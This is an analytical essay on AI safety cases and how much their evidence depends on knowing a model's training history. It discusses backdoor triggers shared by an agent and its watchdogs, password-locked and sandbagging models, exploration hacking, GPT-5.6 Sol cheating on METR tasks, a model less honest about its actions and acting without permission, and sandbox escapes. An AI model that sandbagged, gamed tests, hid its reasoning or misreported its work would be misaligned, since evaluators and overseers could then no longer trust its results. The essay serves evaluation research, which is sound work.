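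To deal with jailbreaks, a company can lock accounts for longer after each failed attempt, as phones do after a wrong PIN. The lock is evidence that doesn't depend on knowing how the model was built. The company can also show that jailbreaks written for public models don't work on its own model, but these tests would be somewhat weaker evidence if the model behaves better when it is being tested.

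The evidence against planted triggers depends heavily on the history. Clymer and colleagues imagine that someone has trained every model in the system to misbehave on seeing the string "1938yz". If the agent and the watchdogs all read it, they all misbehave at once. The attacker could be an outsider who put poisoned text on the internet or an insider who altered the training. The evidence against outsiders is that the developer thoroughly filtered the pre-training data, and the evidence against insiders is that it had strong internal security.

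Both are facts about the past, and a reviewer without records doesn't know either one. Security also has to have been good during training, so even an excellent audit after release doesn't settle whether somebody changed a dataset six months earlier. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues named malicious developers as the inside threat. If AI agents now write the code and prepare the data, a developer making this argument also has to cover what those agents could have altered.

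### Arguments that begin with training

Clymer and colleagues list several kinds of evidence for models that fake good behaviour, including predictions based on the biases of the training process. Many different models could fit the same training data, but a training method tends to produce some of them more often than others. If researchers understood that tendency well enough, they could predict how a model would behave in situations that did not occur in training. This evidence depends entirely on the model's history, because the prediction starts from the training method, the data and the scoring rules.

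Anthropic's three ASL-4 sketches support the claim that a model capable of serious sabotage will not carry it out. One uses evidence from the model's internals, one uses control measures, and one analyzes incentives in training. The incentives sketch rests on the claim that no part of training would have rewarded the model for developing harmful goals, so the developer has to know every stage that could have shaped the model's goals. One poorly understood reward environment would leave a gap. The other two sketches concern the finished model and the system around it, so they depend less on training records.

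Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, go furthest in this direction. Their top claim is that an AI agent doing research inside a company will not sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The developer trains the agent through debates in which another AI system points out flaws in its answers. The argument has four parts:

- The agent has become good at the debate game.
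- Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
- It will not become much less honest during deployment.
- The setting in which it works can tolerate some errors.

Testers could check the first part on the finished agent, and the fourth is about how the company uses it. The second depends on training, because the sketch requires guarantees that the agent explored widely enough to learn honesty from the game. Without those guarantees, an agent could win debates and still keep dishonest strategies that it never tried in training and that were therefore never corrected. The third part depends on training that continues after release. So a reviewer who received the agent with no records could confirm that it debates well but would have little reason to believe that it was honest.

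Deference arguments can depend on the histories of several models. Clymer and colleagues describe bootstrapping, in which developers use a weaker AI system that they trust to help develop a slightly stronger one, then use that one to develop the next. The steps are small so that the developers never have to trust a system far outside the range in which they tested it. The final adviser's credibility therefore depends partly on the earlier steps. If the records for one step are missing, the reviewer doesn't know whether a trustworthy system did that work and needs other evidence that the adviser can be trusted.

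Clymer and colleagues also describe testbeds, which test the auditors. Someone trains models with known behaviour, and the auditors try to predict what the models will do. Good predictions show that the auditing method works on those models. To apply that finding to the real model, a developer assumes that the real model resembles the testbed models in the ways that matter to the auditors. The usual reason to assume this would be a similar training method, so testbeds are conditional evidence. A reviewer with the weights could look for other similarities, but behaviour that nobody thought to plant in the testbed would remain a problem.

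Clymer and colleagues also list formal certification as a trustworthiness argument. It is a deductive argument that a model has some exactly stated safety property. If the proof is correct and is about the finished weights, accepting it doesn't require knowing how the model was built, though the proven property may not amount to safety.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The implied top claim is that the run can continue safely. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to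 make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company.

Most of the proposal covers steps developers would take while building the model, which later become part of its history. OpenAI wants them to clean up training datasets, using both AI agents and manual review, and to adjust graders (the programs that score the model's attempts) to penalise cheating. These steps would support a later claim that training did not reward bad behaviour. But using agents adds another premise, because the reviewer has to trust the agents as well as the cleaned dataset.

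OpenAI also wants to keep automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning. If graders penalized the model for writing down plans to cheat, it might learn to leave them out, and a monitor that reads the reasoning would then find less even if the cheating continued. A reviewer who wants to use clean-looking reasoning as evidence therefore needs to know that the graders never saw it. This is a process premise about one feature of the training, and a developer could support it with the training code.

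The guidelines recommend storing agents' transcripts in write-once form, so nobody can edit them later. This makes one part of the record more credible, though the transcripts are still evidence about the model's history. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers should also be able to find every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned, such as generating training data or scoring other models, so that they can remove its influence. Without a record of how models are related, the effects of a bad grader could pass into its successors without anyone knowing where to look.

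Some of the evidence OpenAI asks for depends much less on how the model learned. Developers would put models in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, and repeatedly attack those sandboxes with versions of the model saved during training. They would also attack any service the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. A successful escape proves there is a hole, however the attacking model was trained. Failed attacks are weaker evidence that no hole exists, because the attacking models might not have tried their best. Live monitoring, with an alert that can pause the run, limits the harm either way. IT之家 adds that the run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

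The safety documents would go to several senior managers, including a research lead or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. OpenAI wants the managers responsible for the run to answer for the safety argument in their performance reviews. A reviewer might reasonably trust the documentation more because of this, but the managers' signatures are evidence about the decision and add little about what the model will do.

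OpenAI recently cancelled a release because of evidence that did not require knowing how the model was built. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission. OpenAI could treat the dishonesty as a reason not to release the model without explaining how training had caused it. But OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base model, and for those the cause will matter.

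In November, OpenAI reported that it had started using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, with safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. During training, when the company is less sure of a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxes and monitoring. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to escape. As models gain access to more of the world, the safety case depends more on their alignment, and so more on the history of how they were built.

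Outside assessors are now examining some of that history. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims. One is "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means secretly working against the developers' intentions. The others are that strong tests and red-teaming don't bring out subversion, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

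The claim about training depends on the history by definition, and OpenAI will give Apollo relevant training data, saved versions of models and records of training changes for its first stage. The other three claims are conditional, because each relies on models not hiding what they are doing. The public may still not see everything behind the conclusions, because OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, and Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But Apollo can explain how a redaction limits what readers can check.

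The newest proposal concerns when a developer should have to make a safety case. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability threshold. They would base the thresholds on perplexity combined with other evaluations. A reviewer with the finished model could measure its perplexity on new text without any training records. But OpenAI's published scores come from its internal code, which outsiders can't use to check them. OpenAI's chief scientist also concedes that scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous while its perplexity stayed the same.

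### The evidence sorted by grade

The table grades each piece of evidence as independent of the model's history, conditional, or dependent. The sketches imply many of the premises without stating them.

| Evidence | Source | Grade | Process premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on stand-in tasks after fine-tuning | Clymer and colleagues | Conditional | Nothing in training produced a model that resists fine-tuning |
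| Forecast of ability from training compute | Clymer and colleagues | Dependent | The compute figure is right, and the usual relationship between compute and ability applies |
| Failure on capture-the-flag tasks | Goemans and colleagues | Conditional | Training gave the model no reason to fail on purpose |
| Fine-tuned score that fits the scaling trend | Goemans and colleagues | Dependent | The developer trained the whole family in a similar way, and earlier models were trying |
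| Monitoring for new kinds of attack after release | Goemans and colleagues | Independent | None |
| Failure on tests of stealth and situational awareness | Phuong and colleagues | Conditional | Training gave the model no reason to hide these abilities |
| Inability to manipulate employees | Dassanayake and colleagues | Conditional | Training gave the model no reason to hide its persuasiveness |
| Low failure rates in a fault-tolerant system | Clymer and colleagues | Conditional | Training gave the agent and watchdogs no common cause of failure |
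| Watchdogs trained on different data | Clymer and colleagues | Dependent | The datasets really differed |
| Measured overlap between watchdogs' mistakes | Clymer and colleagues | Conditional | Training left no shared blind spot outside the tests |
| Filtering of pre-training data | Clymer and colleagues | Dependent | The filter covered all the data and caught any poisoned text |
| Internal security against planted triggers | Clymer and colleagues | Dependent | No person or AI agent tampered with training |
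| Predictions from the biases of training | Clymer and colleagues | Dependent | The method, data and scoring rules are known |
| Testbeds | Clymer and colleagues | Conditional | The real model's training resembles that of the testbed models |
| Bootstrapped AI advisers | Clymer and colleagues | Dependent | A trustworthy system did the work at every step |
| Formal certification of the finished model | Clymer and colleagues | Independent | None |
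| Analysis of incentives in training | Anthropic | Dependent | No stage of training rewarded harmful goals |
| Honesty taught through debate | Buhl, Pfau and colleagues | Dependent | The agent explored widely enough in training, which continues after release |
| Reviewed datasets and adjusted graders | OpenAI, in The Indian Express | Dependent | The reviewers, including AI agents, found the flaws that mattered |
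| Written reasoning with no sign of cheating | OpenAI, in The Indian Express | Conditional | Graders never saw the reasoning |
| Escape from a sandbox | OpenAI, in The Indian Express | Independent | None |
| Failed attempts to escape from a sandbox | OpenAI, in The Indian Express | Conditional | Training gave the attacking models no reason to hold back |
| Tracing of a misaligned model's later uses | OpenAI, in IT之家 | Dependent | The records of data generation and scoring are complete |
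| Finding that training did not reward subversion | Apollo, in thezvi | Dependent | The records given to the assessors are complete and accurate |

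## Tests showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Goemans and colleagues call inability, the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability, the simplest and best understood argument for a safety case. In 2024 developers mostly relied on it, whether or not they stated it. The hard part is showing that a low test score means the model lacks the capability.

### From a low score to a claim of inability

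The chatbot that might help an amateur grow a virus shows the steps. The numbers are invented.

| Step | In the virus example | If nobody knows the model's history |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | An amateur's experiments fail, and the chatbot explains how to fix them | Unaffected, because the threat concerns amateurs and viruses |
| Proxy task | 200 laboratory problems written by virologists | Unaffected, because virologists can judge the problems |
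| Threshold | Experts agree that a chatbot scoring under 30% would be no real help | Unaffected |
| Elicitation | Testers try prompts, tools and extra training to get the best score they can | Weakened, because testers don't know how much effort is enough |
| Low score | The chatbot solves 6 problems | Unaffected as a record of what happened |
| Conclusion | The chatbot cannot give the advice | Weakened, because it depends on the elicitation |

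On a test with a few hundred problems, chance alone is unlikely to make a model look much weaker than it is. A chatbot that solves 6 of 200 problems might have a true success rate of 6%, but a rate of 30% is very unlikely. Adding more problems would only make the estimate more precise.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions they rely on when they infer from tests that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Outside experts would review the defence, and development would stop if it was inadequate. The paper lists three such assumptions for a model that already exists: that the testers considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the proxy task can't do the real one, and that the testers brought out the model's full ability.

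Barnett and Thiergart think a developer might be able to justify all three when the danger is that people misuse the model. The testers then need to think of only the threats that malicious people would think of, although that is hard if those people work for a government. They are much more pessimistic when the danger is that the model acts on its own. A model may notice threats that people miss, or do harm by a route that doesn't require the proxy skill. The testers would also have to get close to the true limit of the model's abilities, and nobody knows how to show that they have.

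Barnett and Thiergart's reasoning about misuse and elicitation is useful for a model with no records of how it was built. The developer can let testers fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. If the testers can't elicit a dangerous capability, worse-equipped attackers probably can't either, however the developer built the model. The exception is an attacker who has something the testers lack. If someone planted a password during training and gave it to a criminal group, the group could get far better answers than the testers did. They mention deliberate underperformance only in connection with models acting on their own, but a planted password makes it a misuse problem too.

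Developers also use tests to predict whether their next model will be dangerous. They look for precursor abilities, lesser skills they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind these forecasts.

| Assumption about future models | Can a developer justify it? |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered every threat the next model could pose | Perhaps for misuse, but not yet; not for models acting on their own |
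| The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for models acting on their own |
| The dangerous ability can't appear without the precursors | Not rigorously at present |
| Testers have brought out the precursor abilities in full | Perhaps for misuse; unclear for models acting on their own |
| Enough training compute separates the precursors from the dangerous ability for a test to catch them | No |
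| Testers are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, especially if developers have to report honestly |
| The forecasts are accurate | Only with a track record, which doesn't exist yet |

Tracking what makes models more capable requires information about compute, architecture, data quality and training methods, all of which are facts about the development process. Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about this assumption than about some others, but it is the one that a reviewer without development records could do least to check.

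### When the test has leaked into the training data

Leaked answers seldom make a dangerous model look safe, but they can still cause trouble for a claim of inability.

Suppose the chatbot solves 70 of the 200 problems, which is above the threshold. The developer replies that the model memorised the answers and still can't help an amateur. With good records, the developer could show that the problems were in the training data. Without records, a reviewer can ask virologists to write 200 new problems of the same difficulty and keep them private. If the chatbot solves only 8 of these, memorisation is a good explanation for the old score. If it solves 65, the ability is real. The reviewer has to show that the new problems are no harder than the old ones, for example by giving both sets to the same human experts.

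A leak can also lower a score, if the model learns from it what a test looks like. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write subtly faulty code whenever a task contained a line that loads Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations. The model's code passed about 65% of checks when the task lacked that line and about 20% when the task included it. The researchers planted this behaviour, but test code on the public internet often contains such lines, and a model could learn to associate them with being tested.

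Reviewers can use records of the training data to work out which tests the model had probably seen. If they lack those records, they should change the format of the test as well as the questions.

### When testers fail to bring out the ability

A model can score zero because it refuses to answer. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó un modelo de IA que halló 81 fallas graves* (2026) reports an example from the system card (a company's published account of a model's tests and risks) for GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI built for security work. The test used known flaws in programs such as GitLab and PostgreSQL. GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's general model, refused every task with its safeguards on, so its score of zero is no evidence of what it could do with them off.

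Outside testers who have only the commercial version of a model routinely struggle to show that it lacks a capability. Charnock and colleagues point out that safeguards can hide the upper limit of a model's abilities, and that query limits can prevent a statistically useful result. They suggest letting testers use a version that doesn't refuse. Reading the model's written reasoning also helps testers tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it.

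Refusals are easy to see, but *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studies abilities that are harder to spot. Under its definition, a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the ability, gets the model to show it. For translating French words, a prompt asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one containing a French dictionary isn't. Showing that a model lacks an ability is therefore hard, because a reasonable prompt that nobody has tried might reveal it.

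Few natural examples of hidden abilities are known, so Greenblatt and colleagues made some. They trained models with 7 billion weights to perform as well as they could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The tasks were coding, mathematics, finding mistakes in code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

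Fine-tuning on correct examples recovered most of the hidden ability. Tasks with long answers often needed only one example, while MMLU needed a few hundred. Examples from one subject usually unlocked the ability in others, even when each subject had its own password.

The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from a mediocre model, scores rose only part of the way, however many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of evaluations like Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude.

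Reinforcement learning needs no examples, only a way to score attempts, but it was less reliable. It recovered most of the coding ability. In mathematics, however, the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it hardly ever got a right answer, so training had almost nothing to strengthen. This is a problem for testing the most dangerous abilities, because if a model can plan attacks better than any person, nobody can write correct examples and testers have to rely on reinforcement learning.

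The amount of training needed to unlock a model also depended on when it had learned the lock. In a toy experiment with models of 18 million weights, those that learned the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those that learned it afterwards. A tester who knew when a model had learned its behavior could plan for this.

A tester who doesn't know how a model was built can train it for much longer than seems necessary to bring out hidden abilities. The tester can also check the method first by having a colleague lock a harmless ability behind a password in a copy of the model, then trying to recover it without the password. If that works, the method can undo at least that kind of lock in that model. It may not undo a habit learned in pre-training, and real hidden abilities may be harder to recover than planted ones. Greenblatt and colleagues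 trained their models to be good at the tasks before locking them, which probably made the abilities easier to recover.

Fine-tuning tests don't measure what a model could do with better tools or a much larger training run, so testers still need a wide safety margin, measured after fine-tuning.

### When the model underperforms on purpose

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that tested whether auditors could catch a sandbagging model. The UK AI Security Institute ran it with people from Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI, using two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared five models, two of which did worse than they could unless the prompt contained a password. The blue team had to say which models were sandbagging and on which tasks.

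The rules put the blue team in much the same position as a reviewer with no records. They had the weights of all five models, but the organisers didn't tell them how the red team had trained the models. The rules also barred them from working out which public models the five came from, since they could then have compared scores.

For the first 160 person-hours, the blue team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' activations. For the next 80, they could also train the models. Their judgment of a model counted as correct if they put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger, or 50% or less for an honest model.

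| Model | What the red team had made | Probability of sandbagging, before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A sandbagger that imitates a weaker model on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A sandbagger that holds back only on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | An honest model that overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | An honest model that sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
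| Yew | An honest small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated its probabilities to have a chance of winning, but its judgment was still poor. The team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was the worse of the two sandbaggers. The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked genuine.

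Yew was a copy of a small public model with extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected better performance from a model of its padded size, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious. One line in a training record would have removed the suspicion.

When the blue team fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct answer from each test, its scores rose above even those it reached with the password. The team ran out of time to do this for Oak's hacking tasks, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13, so some of the gain was probably new learning. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of honest models, including Baobab's by 10 points on a difficult science exam. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe after training on one winning game, because their opponent always played the same moves and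 they could repeat the game.

These gains make it hard to tell which models were sandbagging, but for a safety case the developer only needs to know how high the model can score. Training on a single correct answer brought out the full hidden ability of both sandbaggers. If training makes an honest model look more capable than it was, the developer will be too cautious, which is better than not being cautious enough.

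Taylor and colleagues give several reasons not to rely on this too much. A model that sandbags for reasons of its own may be harder to unlock than one with a planted password. The final game had only two sandbaggers, both made from the same public model, and all the tests had clear right answers. Training on examples from other tasks helped with Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, but not with narrow sandbagging like Oak's. So the tester needs a correct example of the dangerous task itself, or something very close to it.

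Jang and colleagues made "locked" models, which hide an ability by deliberately not trying the right answers when testers have to use reinforcement learning to recover it. When the lock was strong, reinforcement learning failed to recover the coding ability, and in a biology test the model did worse even though the training rewarded right answers. About 100 steps of training on correct examples, which a smaller model could supply, then fully recovered the coding ability. An automated monitor that read only the models' answers could also tell locked models from weak ones. Jang and colleagues call this result encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming.

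In tests of frontier models that nobody had locked, some reasoned explicitly about holding back during training when they had enough information about how the training worked. The tests didn't show whether these models would hold back well enough to matter.

A reviewer could try to measure a model's tendency to sandbag directly, instead of relying on a premise about training. *Propensities Please* (2026) proposes giving a model an obviously harmless test and telling it that the test measures a dangerous ability. The researchers first fine-tune the model on invented documents supporting this claim. They then compare its answers with and without a note describing the questions as part of a fictional "Research Sabotage Assessment Battery".

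The comparison uses only questions that the model got right without the note. Models often answer the same question differently on different attempts, so an honest model would probably get a few wrong the second time, and the researchers would need to look for a larger drop in accuracy. This method requires fine-tuning access but no training records. It would miss a model that recognized the story as false.

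### When the score depends on how testers treat cheating

METR's main measure of a model's ability is its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

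METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends heavily on how METR treats the attempts in which it cheated.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
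|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; far outside the range that METR considers reliable |

According to Transformer, 11.3 hours is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, and 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. The top of the middle interval is more than five years of work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

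None of the three ways to score cheating is obviously right. Counting it as failure is reasonable if the question is whether the model did the task. But using that failure as evidence of inability assumes the model would have failed without the shortcut, which nobody observed. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative. The best solution would be to close the loopholes and run the tasks again, although a capable model may find new ones. METR also thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often a model cheats.

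METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement on OpenAI's risk scale. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. Both are weaker evidence when a reviewer doesn't know how the model was built, because the reviewer has to trust OpenAI's account of its own tests and assume that the new model follows the trend.

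METR stated this kind of premise openly in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It called that model a low-risk, incremental improvement, partly because there were "no risk-critical changes to affordances, architectures or training incentives". The model's time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, which left a much wider margin than GPT-5.6 Sol had, but the claim of inability still relied on a statement about how OpenAI had trained the model.

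### Where claims of inability stood in November 2026

OpenAI no longer claims that its strongest model lacks dangerous cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published on 5 November, announces a model that finds exploitable flaws in software. Infobae reports that the company rates it Critical, the highest level on its scale. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in well-protected real systems and build attacks on them without human help. The previous version, GPT-5.6 Cyber, was rated High.

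Some of the evidence for the model's ability is valid however the model was built. The model helped find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, classified them as high severity and began to publish fixes. The model also built working attacks for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs many servers and all Android phones. GPT-5.6 Sol had built working attacks for 166 with the same test setup.

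On ExploitGym, a test that OpenAI designed and ran itself to measure whether a model can exploit a given flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, up from 32.1% for its predecessor. A model with the company's highest risk rating failed more than half of a relevant test. An attacker may need only one flaw, so the score below which a model counts as lacking the capability has to be much lower than a competent professional's average score.

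The rise from 166 to 948 is also a reason for caution about margins of safety. Some of it probably came from training the model specifically for security work, and some from a stronger underlying model. Someone who had tested only the general model would have had to guess how much the extra training could add.

OpenAI's case for GPT-6 Cyber therefore uses other arguments. As a control measure, OpenAI limits access to a small group of approved customers and checks their identity. It also says that the model avoided attacking out-of-scope services in 99.93% of test cases, even without the safety instructions it has in normal use. This result supports a claim that the model is trustworthy.

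For AI research, METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol was still about what the model could not do. METR said that current models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by escaping human control, more because of their limited ability than their alignment, but that alignment would matter more as models improved.

Biological capabilities are harder to test than hacking, because testers can confirm a working computer attack in minutes but can't responsibly let an amateur try to grow a dangerous virus with a chatbot's help. Developers therefore rely on question sets and stand-in tasks, and some try to estimate the worst case by training a model for the harmful purpose. Jang and colleagues based their biology experiment on one such procedure, which uses reinforcement learning and a search tool, and their locked model resisted it. Testers who use that procedure without access to training records should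 also train the model on correct answers from experts, then test it on questions that those answers don't cover.

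## Red-teaming results and deployment records

A developer that can't claim its model lacks a dangerous ability, as OpenAI can't for GPT-6 Cyber, has to argue that the safeguards hold or that the model behaves well. Two common kinds of evidence are a red team's report that it attacked the system for some number of hours and couldn't make it do harm, and the developer's report that it knows of no serious failure in months of use. Both are reports that no one observed a failure, and anyone can collect them without knowing how the developer built the model.

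A red team searches for a model's worst behavior, while a deployment record shows how it behaves in ordinary use. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in reply to one in ten million ordinary questions, but to one in ten questions phrased in a particular way. Customers who ask a million questions a day would encounter the failure about once every ten days. A red-teamer who thinks of the phrasing would find it in a dozen attempts, and one who doesn't might never find it. Conversely, if a chatbot goes badly wrong on certain dull questions about train times, no attacker would bother to ask them, and only a large amount of ordinary use would reveal the failure.

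Nobody can convert hours of red-teaming into a failure rate for ordinary use, and a year of ordinary customer use without incidents is weak evidence that a model would withstand determined attackers.

### How much a clean run of trials is worth

Suppose a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find out which failure rates a clean run rules out, statisticians look for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

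(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/n. For 99% confidence the figure is about 4.6/n, which is the basis for the nuclear regulator's 46,000 tests.

To claim with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. A red team of 50 people who each made 100 attempts a day would take 600 days to complete them, while a chatbot with a million conversations a day would take three days. If one failure occurs, the developer needs about 4.7 million trials, because it has to show that seeing at most one failure would be unlikely if the true rate were one in a million.

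A service that answers a billion requests a day could fail a thousand times a day and still have a failure rate of only one in a million. For catastrophes, a developer relying on the deployment record alone would need 3,000 deployment periods without a catastrophe to meet the 0.1% threshold of Clymer and colleagues, and 30 million years without one to meet the yearly threshold of one in ten million of Buhl and colleagues. A deployment record is therefore useful for claims about common or moderately rare failures, but claims about catastrophe need other evidence.

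Engineers faced the same problem with the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even this limit leaves about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

They also approach clean runs in a different way, by asking what an observer should expect to happen next. Suppose a program fails at an unknown constant rate of r failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). An observer who begins with no idea of the rate, and treats every value of r as equally plausible, will favour low rates after seeing a clean run of T hours. Averaging over all the rates, weighted by how plausible they now are, gives the chance that the program runs for another t hours without a failure:

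T / (T + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a one in two chance of running for another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of running for another 9,000. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation first.

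Littlewood and Strigini concede that nobody is so ignorant in practice, so they also consider observers who start with a favourable opinion of the program. In one of their examples, the program must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but the developer can test it for only a thousand hours. An observer who accepts the program after a test with no failures must already have given it a 46% chance, so the test raised the observer's estimate by only four percentage points.

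Littlewood and Strigini suggest that optimism about a program's reliability might come from experience with similar software or from faith in the methods used to develop it. A reviewer who doesn't know a model's history has neither of these grounds, and can claim little more reliability than the length of the failure-free test run supports. Even with a good history, they expect only modest gains, because few development methods have a record of success long enough to justify strong belief. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for the most critical systems but recognises that showing extremely high reliability this way is very difficult.

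In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that the limit on what anyone can claim about software depends on how much testing is practical. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though later writers often cited them for one. Computers had become cheap enough to simulate very long tests, and they thought doubt would then shift to whether the test equipment was trustworthy and could recognise a failure. The same applies to language models, since an evaluator can send a chatbot three million automated prompts but then has to rely on another program to judge the answers.

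### Red teams and the attackers they stand in for

A red team's failure to break a system is good evidence only if the team is about as capable as the people who will attack it. Clymer and colleagues require the red team to be "sufficiently competitive" with those people, and with the AI system itself if it might be the attacker. To defend this premise, a developer has to identify the possible human attackers, then estimate their resources and how strongly they want to cause a catastrophe.

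In red-teaming, total effort matters as much as skill. Suppose that finding a way past a safeguard takes 5,000 hours of skilled work on average, with the same chance of success in every hour. A red team that works for 1,000 hours has an 18% chance of finding it. If attackers spend a combined 10,000 hours, they have an 86% chance, and whoever succeeds can tell the others. The red team will probably report, truthfully, that it found nothing, and somebody will probably break the system anyway. Clymer and colleagues describe this as a difference between the conditions of testing and of use, because a model may withstand a small effort to manipulate it but not a large one.

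Attackers outnumber the red team, but according to Clymer and colleagues, the red team has private knowledge of the countermeasures, can refine its attacks more easily, and can use AI assistance. Attackers can use AI too, so the last advantage depends on who has the better model. Clymer and colleagues think these advantages may be enough to offset the attackers' numbers when the AI systems are moderately capable. They are more doubtful about systems that produce superhuman work, because such a system might find a way around the safeguards that no red team had considered.

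Most of this premise concerns people, so a reviewer can judge it without training records by comparing the testers' qualifications, hours and access with those of a plausible criminal group. But without the records, the red team also loses part of its advantage, because it can't use the training history to decide where to look first. Its position is then closer to that of an outsider who has just bought access.

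Clymer and colleagues recommend that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. A competent outside group would write the risk case, describing how the system might cause a catastrophe, and regulators would ensure it received at least as much expert effort as the safety case. This would help if a developer chose a weak red team, but not against a kind of attack that none of the experts had thought of.

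### Repairs between rounds

Testers often work in rounds, and the developer repairs the safeguards in between. Suppose testers find 10 failures in the first 400 hours, 2 in another 400 hours after repairs, and none in 200 hours after more repairs.

The clean last round is weak evidence that the last repairs worked. If the repairs had achieved nothing and the testers were still finding a failure every 200 hours on average, they would have had a 37% chance of finding none in 200 hours. They would need a clean round of about 600 hours to rule out the old rate with 95% confidence. The testers may also have run out of ideas, or the developer may have blocked only the exact prompts they reported. Using new testers for the last round would help to distinguish these explanations from a real improvement.

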